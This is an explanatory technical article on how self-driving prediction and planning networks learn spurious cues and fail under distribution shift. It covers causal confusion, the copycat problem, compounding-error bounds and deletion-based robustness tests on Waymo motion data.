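# Spurious correlations and distribution shift in self-driving prediction and planning, and what they mean for safety assurance

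## How self-driving software predicts and plans, and what changes when conditions change

A self-driving vehicle uses software to do some or all of the driving, which includes sensing the road, forecasting what other road users will do, choosing a path and following it. Engineers once wrote much of that software as explicit rules, but neural networks trained on large collections of recorded driving now do much of the forecasting and a growing share of the path-choosing. These networks learn whatever patterns in the training data help them produce the right output. Some of those patterns reflect how traffic works, but others exist only because of where and how a company made its recordings. The latter can fail in another city, in a scene the recordings barely cover, or after the vehicle has drifted to a position where human drivers seldom are. This matters for safety because a network that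 relies on such patterns can score very well until conditions change.

### One junction, three designs

A car (called the *ego vehicle*) is approaching a junction at about 23 km/h. Ten metres ahead, a cyclist is riding close to the right-hand kerb. Fifteen metres beyond the cyclist, a delivery van is parked half in the lane. A competent human driver would slow down because the cyclist will probably move out around the van.

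A modular system splits this job into stages. *Perception* turns camera images, laser scans (lidar) and radar returns into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 10 metres ahead moving at 4 metres per second and a stationary van 25 metres ahead. *Prediction* (also called motion forecasting) uses that list, and usually a map, to output several paths that each road user might follow over the next few seconds. It might give the cyclist a 70% chance of swinging out around the van, a 20% chance of stopping behind it and a 10% chance of crossing the road to turn left. The *planner* compares possible paths for the self-driving car against those forecasts and picks one, in this case slowing gently to stay behind the cyclist. A controller then converts the path into steering and braking.

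This design is attractive because engineers can find the stage that failed. Aurora, which builds self-driving trucks, describes tracing a mistake at a traffic light by asking whether the system missed the light, misread its colour, mispredicted another driver or chose badly. The weakness is that an error in one stage affects the stages after it. If perception labels the van as slow-moving traffic, prediction may forecast that the cyclist will stay at the kerb, and a planner working correctly from that forecast may start to overtake. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that engineers may tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with good planning.

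An *end-to-end planner* is a single network trained to turn sensor data into a planned path. It takes in camera images, a route instruction ("straight on") and often the *ego status*, meaning the car's own speed, acceleration, heading and recent path. It typically outputs a series of waypoints, the positions the car should reach at set moments over the next few seconds. Training adjusts the whole network, including the parts that process the images, to reduce errors in the final path. Many of these planners keep internal maps, object lists or grids of occupied space. Guan and colleagues still consider them end-to-end because training ties all of these parts to the final path.

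An end-to-end planner may never explicitly predict that the cyclist at the junction will move out. It may instead slow because human drivers slowed in recordings of scenes that looked similar. This works as long as the similarity comes from the cyclist and the van rather than something else in the picture.

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a planner built on a language model that accepts images. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the design as a = H(F(x)). The input x consists of images, an instruction in words and the ego status. F is the vision-language model, which combines these inputs into one internal representation. H is an "action head" that turns the representation into the driving action a. Some heads write the action as text, some compute waypoints as numbers, some choose from a set of candidate paths, and some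 refine random noise into a path step by step. At the junction, a VLA might output "cyclist likely to move out around parked van, slow and stay behind", followed by waypoints. The same network produces the sentence and the path, but that doesn't show that the sentence gives the real reason for the path.

Language models are also slow, so Hu and colleagues distinguish single systems, where the language model produces the action, from dual systems, where it provides guidance and a separate planner generates the path.

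### Learning from recorded drivers

Most of these planners learn mainly by *imitation learning*, which means reproducing recorded human driving. In the simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, engineers collect many recorded moments, each pairing an input x (what the sensors registered) with a response y (the path the human driver then took). Training adjusts the network f to minimise the average distance between f(x) and y. This objective has no term for collisions, for cyclists or for the driver's reasons. Prediction models learn in a similar way, and collecting the correct answers for them takes almost no extra work because the recording already shows what road users such as cyclists did next.

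Software that learns by imitating human drivers can also learn their bad habits. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, gives the example of rolling through stop signs, a common habit that a pure imitator would copy and engineers would then have to patch. The same view of a junction can also call for a left or right turn depending on the destination, so later systems take the route instruction as an input. Imitation is also prone to linking the right action to the wrong cue.

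The main supplement to imitation is *reinforcement learning*, in which the planner drives in simulation and training rewards or penalises the results. Guan and colleagues still rank imitation as the dominant source of training signal, largely because recordings of ordinary driving are plentiful.

### Testing and scoring a plan

An *open-loop test* gives the planner a recorded scene and scores its planned path against the recording. The plan doesn't affect what happens next. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, compares this to stepping into a video replay in which the traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions". In a *closed-loop test*, the planner drives in simulation or on the road, so its steering and braking affect what it sees next.

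Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeatable. According to Guan and colleagues, they cannot measure how well a planner recovers from its own mistakes, and they may reward shortcuts that rely on the ego status. Closed-loop simulation can measure recovery, but its images and traffic differ from real ones. The public benchmark NAVSIM is between the two, using real sensor recordings and other road users who do not react to the plan.

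The usual open-loop score for a planner is *L2 error*, the distance in metres between the planned path and the path the human driver took. Suppose the human driver at our junction slowed behind the cyclist, and two planners propose the following.

| Time | Human driver | Plan A | Error of A | Plan B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 6 m ahead | 6 m ahead | 0 m | 5.5 m ahead | 0.5 m |
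| 2 s | 11 m ahead | 12 m ahead | 1 m | 9 m ahead | 2 m |
| 3 s | 15 m ahead | 19 m ahead, 3 m left | 5 m | 11.5 m ahead | 3.5 m |
| Average | | | 2.0 m | | 2.0 m |

At three seconds, Plan A is 4 metres ahead of the human driver's position and 3 metres to the left, so its L2 error is 5 metres (the square root of 16 + 9), and Plan B gets the same score. Plan B brakes a little harder than the human did, while Plan A pulls out to overtake just as the cyclist moves out around the van. L2 error cannot distinguish between the plans because it measures only the distance from what one driver did on one occasion, and several other paths may have been just as good or better.

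The common score for prediction is *minADE* (minimum average displacement error), the average distance between the true path and the closest of several predicted paths. Suppose the model predicts three paths and the cyclist does swing out. The "swings out" path misses the true position by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres at one, two and three seconds, an average of 0.4. The "stops behind the van" path misses by 1, 3 and 5 metres, an average of 3. The "crosses to turn left" path misses by 0.5, 1.5 and 4 metres, an average of 2. The minADE is the smallest of these averages, 0.4 metres.

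Scoring only the best path is reasonable up to a point, since a forecaster should cover several possible futures, but minADE leaves out the probability assigned to each path. A model that gave 90% to stopping and 5% to swinging out would also score 0.4 metres, and a planner that acted on the most likely forecast would be using a path that is off by 3 metres on average.

### Spurious correlations and three kinds of shift

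Now suppose the company made most of its recordings in a city where delivery vans stop mainly on one-way streets. In those recordings, there is usually no oncoming traffic when a van is parked ahead. This is a *spurious correlation*, a pattern in the training data that links a cue to the right answer even though the cue isn't what makes the answer right. If the planner uses the parked van as its cue to steer out and doesn't use its view of the opposite lane, it has learned a *shortcut*.

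A correlation in the training data does not guarantee that the model has learned to use it as a shortcut, so researchers have to test for the shortcut. New recordings from the same city would not expose it, because the van and the empty lane still occur together there. In a city where vans park on two-way streets, a planner that uses the shortcut pulls out into oncoming cars.

The move between cities is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it encounters in use. A scene that the training data covers poorly or not at all is *out-of-distribution*. P(x) stands for how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y|x) for which response is right given the input. Shift can happen in three ways, which need different remedies.

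**The inputs change.** A new city might have narrower streets, differently shaped vans and cycle lanes of another colour. This changes P(x) but not P(y|x), because a driver should still slow for a cyclist who is about to run out of space. Recordings from the new city help, and a planner that had learned the right cues might need few of them.

**The right response changes.** A planner trained in Paris may meet a similar straight, empty road in London, but there it should keep left, so P(y|x) has changed. The planner errs because it learned well to keep right, and more French recordings would not correct the error.

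**The planner's own actions lead it into unfamiliar states.** The city and the law stay the same, but the car drifts 40 centimetres to the left as it follows the cyclist. Human drivers seldom do this, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back. The planner's next output is less reliable, and the drift grows. Guan and colleagues describe such errors compounding until the car leaves its route or collides. An open-loop test misses this shift almost entirely because it returns the car to the human driver's recorded position at every step.

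### Rare events, permitted conditions and the safety case

The *long tail* is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter for safety. If a thousand kinds of unusual event each occurred once in 10 million miles, a vehicle would meet one every 10,000 miles on average. Waymo writes that it handles "one in a million events" weekly.

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to drive itself. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed in California in August, includes freeways, every speed limit, all rain and fog and all hours of the day, and excludes driverless operation in widespread snow or ice. An ODD describes where a system is designed to drive, but where it may drive can change after the ODD is written. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026)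 reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November because its cars kept entering active construction zones. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that the company then stopped freeway driving nationwide.

The construction zones were on a type of road, and presumably in weather, that the filing allowed. A developer can exclude snow from an ODD by naming it, but excluding every unusual arrangement of cones is much harder.

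A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The ODD defines much of that use, and the evidence comes from test scores, crash records and engineering analysis. If the system relies on a shortcut, a good score under familiar conditions may be weak evidence of safety under the other conditions the argument has to cover.

### Who uses learned prediction and planning

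As of late 2026, robotaxis and driver-supervised cars use learned planning commercially, and truck developers build on it too. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives one of the fuller accounts. In the system it describes, one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini handles rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, the vision-language model can prompt the car to take another route even when the lane beside the fire is clear. Both components feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. A separate validation layer checks that path before the car follows it.

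Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting European approval, describes a system that uses eight cameras and is built around a neural network that imitates good human driving. It is Level 2 on the industry's automation scale, so the driver remains responsible at all times. According to The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi*, Tesla put a few driverless Cybercabs into service in Austin in late summer 2026, hours after the British company Wayve began its own robotaxi service. Wayve's *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere* describes software that learns to drive from data and needs no high-definition maps.

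Other companies combine the learned part with hand-written rules. NVIDIA runs an end-to-end planner beside a "parallel classical safety stack" in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, also at Level 2. It also offers developers a family of open vision-language-action models called Alpamayo. Aurora encodes hard traffic rules, such as stopping at red lights, and its system learns the rest from expert drivers. Torc, another truck developer, adds rule-based models over its machine-learning modules as guardrails.

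The labels "end-to-end" and "modular" are less informative to an outsider than they seem. Tesla's head of AI contrasts the company's single network with rivals' modular systems, as reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. But Waymo's model also passes training signals from end to end, while keeping explicit representations of objects and road layouts. Understanding AI argues that the two companies' systems are alike in *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

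Waymo's two posts name the main components but give no model sizes, no breakdown of the training data by place or type of scene, and no results from tests for shortcuts. Guan and colleagues excluded purely proprietary systems from their survey when there was too little technical detail to compare them. Outside researchers mostly have to study planners whose code they can download, and can only infer how far their findings apply to the fleets on the road.

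## Theory: why imitating drivers can teach the wrong cues

Imitation learning trains a planner to match the recorded driver, regardless of which cues it uses. Theorists have worked out which wrong cues score well in this training and why more recordings may not reveal them. They have also studied how quickly a small error grows once the planner is driving.

### The brake light on the dashboard

The best-known example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings, in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model A receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, and Model B receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both models match the recorded driving closely, but only B drives well on the road. A has learned to brake when the light is on, but when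 A is in control, the light comes on only after A brakes, so A has no cue to start braking.

This is *causal confusion*: the light is an effect of braking, and the model treats it as the cause.

The two cars are a thought experiment. For real tests, de Haan and colleagues used five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained one *policy* (the general term for a learned mapping from inputs to actions) on the ordinary input and another on the same input plus the previous action. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. de Haan and colleagues report these rewards for the games:

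| Game | Ordinary input | With previous action added |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.0 | −4.0 |
| Enduro | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| UpNDown | 80.9 | 24.8 |

All the policies had almost no error on demonstrations held back from training. In Pong, adding the extra number to the input made the policy match those demonstrations more closely but play far worse.

The experimenters planted the misleading cue, so these results don't show that such cues arise naturally in driving. As evidence that they do, de Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by other researchers in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A planner that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, but it had a lower distance score (145 against 269) and averaged more collisions (6.5 ± 5.7 against 3.4 ± 2.6). The collision figures vary widely, and the comparison doesn't establish which cue the first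 planner relied on, but it does show the same symptom of a better score on recordings and worse driving. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) has since applied the planted-cue design in the driving simulator CARLA, overlaying each camera frame with icons that depend on the driver's action.

### Why repeating the last action scores so well

Few planners receive a dashboard brake light as input, but many receive their own car's recent motion. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) called the problem this can cause the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*.

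Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light, recorded at 10 frames a second. The driver holds the brake for 299 frames and presses the accelerator on the 300th, when the light turns green. A planner that repeats the driver's previous action is right on 299 of the 300 frames, or 99.7%. But if that planner controls the stationary car, the previous action is always to brake, so it keeps braking and the car never moves off, even after the light turns green.

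A planner that watches the traffic light would drive much better, but it may score worse. If it misreads the light on 1% of frames, it makes three errors where the copying planner makes one. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, express the comparison as an inequality. Training favours copying when

MSE(θ\*) > ε_CP

θ\* denotes the network settings that would drive best, and MSE(θ\*) is their average squared error on the recordings. ε_CP is the fraction of frames on which the driver's past actions fail to predict the next one, with each miss counted as an error of 1. In the example, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 1/300, or about 0.003, so copying has the lower error.

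The result can depend on the frame rate. At two frames a second, the same wait gives 60 frames, and copying is wrong on one of them, or 1.7%. The planner that responds to the light now has the lower error, even though the driving is the same. Wen and colleagues concede that their argument isn't fully rigorous, since some third setting of the network might both drive well and fit the recordings better than copying does.

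The 2020 paper gives two conditions for the copycat problem. The expert's actions must be strongly correlated over time, and the policy must be able to recover past actions easily from its recent observations. Driving usually meets both. The second can hold even without a speed reading, because two consecutive camera frames that look identical show that the car is standing still. Removing one source of this information may only make the policy rely on another. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports that when developers withheld a drone controller's last velocity command from its inputs, the controller used the measured velocity as a shortcut instead.

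Wen and colleagues also looked for copying of past actions in six simulated robot tasks. They trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. If imitators copy, their actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and in all six tasks they were. For a simulated humanoid, the prediction error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.02 for the imitator. The tasks with the most predictable imitators also tended to have the lowest rewards, and some simulated cheetahs never started to run.

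A car that sits at a green light is mostly a nuisance, but the same habit is much more dangerous when a pedestrian crosses the road. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the human driver brakes at once, while a copying planner carries on as before and brakes late or not at all. A copying planner does well even on new recordings, so the usual check of testing it on recordings held back from training won't catch the problem. Chuang, Yang and colleagues stress that this differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data and does badly on new recordings.

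### Context as a common cause

The parked van in a city of one-way streets is a misleading cue that has nothing to do with the car's own past actions. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, describe cues of this kind with a causal graph, in which an arrow means that one thing influences another:

```
        C
       / \
      v   v
      S -> Y
```

S is the scene as the car perceives it, Y is the plan, and C is the context, which includes weather, road layout, traffic density and biases in how the company collected its data. The arrow from S to Y represents the influence that the planner should learn. But C is a *confounder*, meaning that it affects both what appears in the scene and what drivers do, so S and Y can be correlated in the recordings even where S has no influence on Y.

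If C is known, there is a standard correction, the adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_c P(Y | S, C = c) P(C = c)

A model trained by ordinary imitation learns P(Y | S), which is how often drivers chose plan Y when scene S happened to occur. P(Y | do(S)) is how often drivers would choose Y if an experimenter deliberately set up the scene, whatever the context. On the right-hand side, c stands for one context. P(Y | S, C = c) is how often drivers chose Y in scene S in that context, and P(C = c) is how common that context is overall. Σ_c adds up the products of these two terms over all contexts.

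Let S be "van parked ahead" and Y be "pull out without waiting". Suppose 40% of the driving is on one-way streets, but 90% of the encounters with parked vans happen there. With a van ahead, drivers pull straight out 95% of the time on one-way streets and 30% of the time on two-way streets. Then:

P(Y | S) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885

P(Y | do(S)) = 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.56

A planner that detects only the van learns that pulling straight out is right 88.5% of the time. If an experimenter placed vans regardless of street type, drivers would pull straight out 56% of the time.

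The adjusted figure is still a poor driving rule. In a city with only two-way streets, the right figure would be 30%. The formula removes the bias caused by where vans parked, but it doesn't make a planner check whether the opposite lane is clear, as a driver should.

It also requires C to cover every common cause, and the recordings to include the scene in each context. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to an end-to-end planner in *CausalVAD*, but acknowledge that its context is hidden and has many dimensions. They therefore cluster the planner's internal representations of the training scenes and treat each cluster as a context. In one of their examples, a planner learns "intersection means slow down" because other cars in the recordings brake mostly at intersections. It might then slow at empty intersections and react slowly to a car braking anywhere else. The correction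 works only as well as the clusters match the contexts that matter, and no cluster is guaranteed to correspond to, say, one-way streets.

### Cues that accompany the cause everywhere

Suppose that in every recording, each pedestrian in the road is on a zebra crossing. One planner has learned to brake for any person in the road, and another only for a person on a zebra crossing. The two planners give the same output on every recorded frame, so their training error is the same on any measure. As with the parked van, more recordings of the same kind would not change this, because none would contain a person in the road away from a crossing. Which rule the network learns then depends on other things, such as which is easier to learn.

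One response, proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019), is to split the training data into environments, which for driving might be cities, and keep only the relationships that hold in all of them. The method learns a representation of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Suppose 99% of pedestrians in the road were on crossings in one city and 90% in another. Ordinary training might produce a model that relies on crossings as a cue for braking despite the exceptions. Because the link between crossings and braking differs between the cities, invariant risk minimization could discard it.

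If the figure is 100% in every city, the zebra-crossing rule is as stable as the right one, so the method cannot reject it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states that the method works only if spurious correlations vary across the training environments. The experimenters created that variation deliberately, which a company can do only for cues it already suspects. Variation may not be enough, since *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs a simple case in which the method selects a predictor that does worse in new environments.

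Standard algorithms for discovering causes in recorded data have a related weakness, which de Haan and colleagues describe in an appendix. These algorithms test whether the current scene helps to predict the driver's action once the previous scene and action are known. If the previous scene and action fully determine the current scene, as they can in a simulator, then including the current scene doesn't improve the prediction. The algorithm therefore rules out the current scene as a cause of the driver's action, even if the driver was responding only to that scene.

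Choosing between cues that fit the recordings equally well takes information from outside the recordings. De Haan and colleagues got it through interventions. They trained a network that could run with any subset of its inputs switched off, tried different subsets on the task, and kept those that earned the most reward. For the hill-climbing car and the hopping robot, this found the correct inputs within tens of attempts. In Pong, it raised the reward from −4.0 to 11.6 after 1,000 attempts. Trial and error is easy in Pong, but a carmaker would have to do it in simulation, and would detect the zebra-crossing rule only if the simulator included people crossing elsewhere.

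Guo and colleagues instead use physics to calculate whether each object could affect the car, based on its type, its distance from the car's path and the time until a collision. If an object changes the plan but couldn't physically matter, that is evidence of a shortcut. This method doesn't depend on what the recordings contain, but it can misjudge objects that matter for other reasons. For example, a child standing still on the pavement would score close to zero because the child is outside the car's path and not on course to hit anything, even though a careful driver would slow down.

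### How small errors grow

If the red-light recording lasted a full minute, with 30 seconds of waiting and 30 seconds of driving away, the copying planner would be wrong on one frame in 600. On the road, that one mistake would keep the car stopped at the line for the remaining 300 or so steps.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general worst case for behaviour cloning:

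J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

J(π) is the expected total cost of a drive by the learned policy π, and J(π\*) is the expected total cost when the expert drives. T is the number of steps in the drive, and each step costs between 0 and 1. ε is the probability that the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert's in situations the expert encounters.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) explains where the square comes from. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the policy never recovers, it loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying the two and summing over all t gives an expected loss of at most T²ε (and never more than T). The bound contains T² because a longer drive has both more chances for a mistake and more steps to lose after one.

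Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Engineers train a policy on expert driving, let it drive, and ask the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached. They add these answers to the dataset, retrain and repeat. The final data includes situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to, such as being 40 centimetres too far left. With enough rounds, the policy's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε, which grows in proportion to T. Here ε is the error in situations the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

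The table below assumes ten steps a second and an error on one step in 1,000. For DAgger, it also assumes that a mistake adds at most two seconds of error (u = 20).

| Length of drive | Steps (T) | Worst-case bound, T²ε | Expected loss if never recovering | DAgger bound, uTε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 100 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 30 s | 300 | 90 | 41 | 6 |
| 60 s | 600 | 360 | 149 | 12 |

Doubling the drive from 30 to 60 seconds quadruples the worst-case bound for behaviour cloning but only doubles the bound for DAgger. This comparison slightly favours DAgger, because a policy that must handle a wider range of situations may make more errors per step.

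The assumption about u matters more. A driver can correct a 40-centimetre drift in a second or two but can't undo pulling out in front of an oncoming lorry. Ross and colleagues note that u can grow with T, in which case the bound is quadratic again. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, querying the expert doesn't improve on quadratic growth. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weakest for the mistakes that matter most for safety. DAgger is also awkward to use, because people find it hard to give the right steering response for a car they aren't controlling.

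*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that behaviour cloning can achieve linear growth without further help from the expert. The result requires a particular training objective (the logarithmic loss), a model that can represent the expert exactly, and an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Human drivers don't, and quadratic growth can return when the expert's behaviour varies.

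The worst case is more severe when actions are continuous, as steering and acceleration are. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where disturbances naturally die away. This holds for imitators whose output is a smooth, fixed function of the current state. It need not hold if the expert's data is spread widely enough around the usual path, or if the policy commits to several actions at a time. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gets back to linear growth by assuming a stable system and a continuity condition on the policy. It is hard to tell from the proofs which of these cases describes a particular driving planner.

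### Whether the problem is really causal

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), four of the five then at Aurora, dispute the causal diagnosis. They point out that de Haan and colleagues' experiments had no hidden common cause, because the data included the previous state and action. In that case P(Y | do(S)) equals P(Y | S), and plain behaviour cloning would recover the expert's policy given unlimited, varied data and a flexible enough model. They attribute the failures to limited data or a limited model, and say feedback makes them worse because the policy's mistakes affect its next inputs.

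"Feedback in Imitation Learning: The Three Regimes of Covariate Shift" distinguishes three levels of difficulty. In the easy case, the model can represent the expert, and more data is enough. In the "Goldilocks" case, the model can't represent the expert, but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally, so a simulator and the existing recordings can correct the policy. In the hard case, the model can't represent the expert and the policy gets into some situations the expert never visits, so someone has to ask the expert what to do there. Popular imitation benchmarks turned out to be easy, and plain behaviour cloning did very well on them. Good results on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about driving.

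The disagreement affects whether a developer should collect more examples of recovery from mistakes or look for missing context. Spencer and colleagues' account seems sufficient for a planner that drifts or copies its last action, but it doesn't cover one whose inputs leave out the type of street. They accept that a hidden common cause would do harm even with unlimited data. The zebra-crossing rule is a problem on either account because the training data lacks the scenes that would correct it.

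The theory shows that shortcuts can arise and that good scores on recordings can't rule them out, but how often trained planners use them has to be measured. The bounds describe the worst case, de Haan and colleagues deliberately added the cues they studied, and the copycat inequality depends on the error of the best-driving network, which nobody knows for a real planner. Guo and colleagues measured how much individual road users influence the plans of SparseDrive, a published end-to-end planner, by removing them from its internal representation one at a time. Road users that could physically matter had on average 9.5 times as much influence on the plan as those that couldn't. In individual frames, though, an irrelevant road user sometimes shifted the plan as much as a relevant one.

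## Tests that delete irrelevant road users from prediction scenes

Suppose there is a supermarket car park 60 metres beyond the junction with the cyclist and the delivery van. A human driver would handle the cyclist the same way whether the car park was full or empty, so a prediction model's forecast shouldn't depend on the parked cars either. An experimenter can check this by deleting those cars and running the model again. This is easier with a prediction model that takes a list of road users as input than with a planner that uses cameras, because deleting a car from a camera image leaves a hole.

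In *Causal Agents* (2022), Roelofs, Sun and colleagues ran this test at Google and Waymo on tens of thousands of recorded scenes. Theirs was the first such test to rely on people's judgements of which road users matter.

### Deciding who is irrelevant

The scenes came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic. Labellers watched 20-second recordings and marked every car, cyclist and pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in the ego vehicle's place. Five people labelled each scene, and one vote was enough to classify a road user as "causal". The labellers also had to include anyone they were unsure about, because deleting a road user who mattered would spoil the test. Twenty-four percent of the causal road users had only one vote.

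Even with this generous rule, on average only 13% of the road users in a scene were causal. Causal road users averaged 28 metres from the ego vehicle, compared with 49 metres for all road users, and cyclists were more likely to be causal than cars or pedestrians. Later work, including the benchmark *ControlledShifts* (2026), has used the labels for other purposes.

The experimenters made four altered copies of the scenes. The first removes every non-causal road user. The second removes a random selection of non-causal road users, equal in number to the causal ones in the scene. The third removes everything that stays within 10 centimetres of the same spot, such as parked cars, and making it requires no labels. The fourth removes the causal road users, to check that the models respond to them.

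They ran the copies through six models built on three architectures, MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer, with 15 million to 125 million parameters. Some models learned to forecast only the ego vehicle's path, and others learned to forecast everyone's. The test scored only their forecasts for the ego vehicle, using the best of six predicted paths over up to eight seconds.

### What the headline figure measures

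Deleting irrelevant road users made some forecasts worse and others better. These changes would cancel out in a plain average, so Roelofs and colleagues averaged the absolute value of each scene's change in minADE. Here is an example with three invented scenes.

| Scene | minADE before | minADE after | Change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.50 m | +0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| 2 | 0.50 m | 0.30 m | −0.20 m | 0.20 m |
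| 3 | 0.40 m | 0.40 m | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.40 m | 0.40 m | 0 | 0.13 m |

The average minADE is unchanged, but the average absolute change is 0.13 metres, or 33% of the original 0.40. It makes sense to count improvements as sensitivity, because a forecast that gets better when a distant parked car is deleted must also have depended on that car. But the 33% doesn't mean that the forecasts became a third worse.

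When Roelofs and colleagues deleted all the non-causal road users, the absolute change in minADE was between 0.07 and 0.23 metres depending on the model, or 25–38% of the original value. The net change was much smaller. For MultiPath++, the most sensitive model in relative terms, average minADE rose 5%, from 0.376 to 0.395 metres.

Deleting irrelevant road users changed the prediction error by no more than 0.1 metres in most scenes, but by over a metre in some and by as much as 8 metres in a few. Roelofs and colleagues illustrate one scene in which the ego vehicle turned right. With all road users present, SceneTransformer's best predicted path was off by an average of 0.282 metres. Without the irrelevant ones, none of its six predicted paths included the right turn, and the error was 4.17 metres. In another scene, MultiPath++ predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road.

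### Why deleting relevant road users can improve the score

| Road users deleted | Absolute change, average of six models | Scenes in which MultiPath++ improved |
|---|---|---|
| All non-causal | 0.131 m | 43.0% |
| Non-causal, same number as causal | 0.051 m | 49.6% |
| Stationary | 0.089 m | 51.0% |
| All causal | 0.145 m | 42.7% |

The last row is puzzling because the error fell in 42.7% of scenes when it should have risen. If the cyclist at the junction is deleted, a good model should forecast that the ego vehicle will continue at speed, but in the recording the ego vehicle slowed down.

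Chance is probably part of the explanation. Any disturbance will move the closest of the six paths slightly nearer to the truth in some scenes and further away in others. If deletion only disturbed the forecasts at random, about half the scenes would improve, as happened with stationary road users. The generous labelling rule also means that some "causal" road users had no real effect on the driver. Deleting the causal road users did raise the average error, from 0.376 to 0.425 metres for MultiPath++, so the losses outweighed the gains.

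Another possibility is that some road users mislead the model. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to look for such road users. A Shapley value averages the effect of adding one road user over all combinations of the others. Suppose a model's error is 1.2 metres with no neighbours in the input, 1.0 with only neighbour A, 1.3 with only B and 1.1 with both. Adding A lowers the error by 0.2 metres whether or not B is present, while adding B always raises it by 0.1, so B is misleading the model and deleting it improves the forecast.

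The QEANet model's average error was 1.053 metres with all neighbours, 1.116 with none, and 0.961 with only the helpful ones. The comparison somewhat overstates the harm from unhelpful neighbours, because the experimenters used the true path to decide which neighbours were helpful, and selecting inputs that happened to lower the error will always make the result look better. The effect varies a lot by model. For MTR and EDA, two models trained on Waymo's data, dropping the unhelpful neighbours reduced the error by less than 1%.

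Jost and colleagues got a more worrying result when they trained QEANet five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The five trained models agreed on which neighbours were helpful only slightly more than would be expected by chance. If QEANet had learned which road users matter in traffic, agreement should have been much higher.

### More data and random dropping

More training data made MultiPath++ less sensitive to the deletion of non-causal road users. Deleting them changed its minADE by 37% when it was trained on 10% of the training set, 28% with half the set, and 25% with all of it. The second half of the data therefore reduced the change by only three percentage points.

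Roelofs and colleagues also deleted road users at random during training, each with a probability of 10%. This cut the sensitivity from 25.1% to 22.0%, but raised the model's ordinary error from 0.900 to 0.948 metres. Dropping only stationary road users worked better overall, with a sensitivity of 22.3% and an ordinary error of 0.819 metres. In a separate experiment, they used the human labels to drop only non-causal road users. Sensitivity fell from 38.0% to 37.0%, a small improvement given that the labelling took five people per scene. In *Curb Your Attention* (2024), Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues later changed the model to filter out neighbours it estimates to be irrelevant, and reported up to 54% better robustness on the deletion test.

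Roelofs and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the sensitivity. A model may have overfitted to details such as the number of cars in a faraway car park. It may use other vehicles to work out where the road goes, even though it has a map. Or the training data may contain few scenes like the altered one, since deleting 87% of the road users leaves a nearly empty street. The first two would be shortcuts, but the third is a reaction to an out-of-distribution scene and would occur even if the model had not relied on anything spurious in the original.

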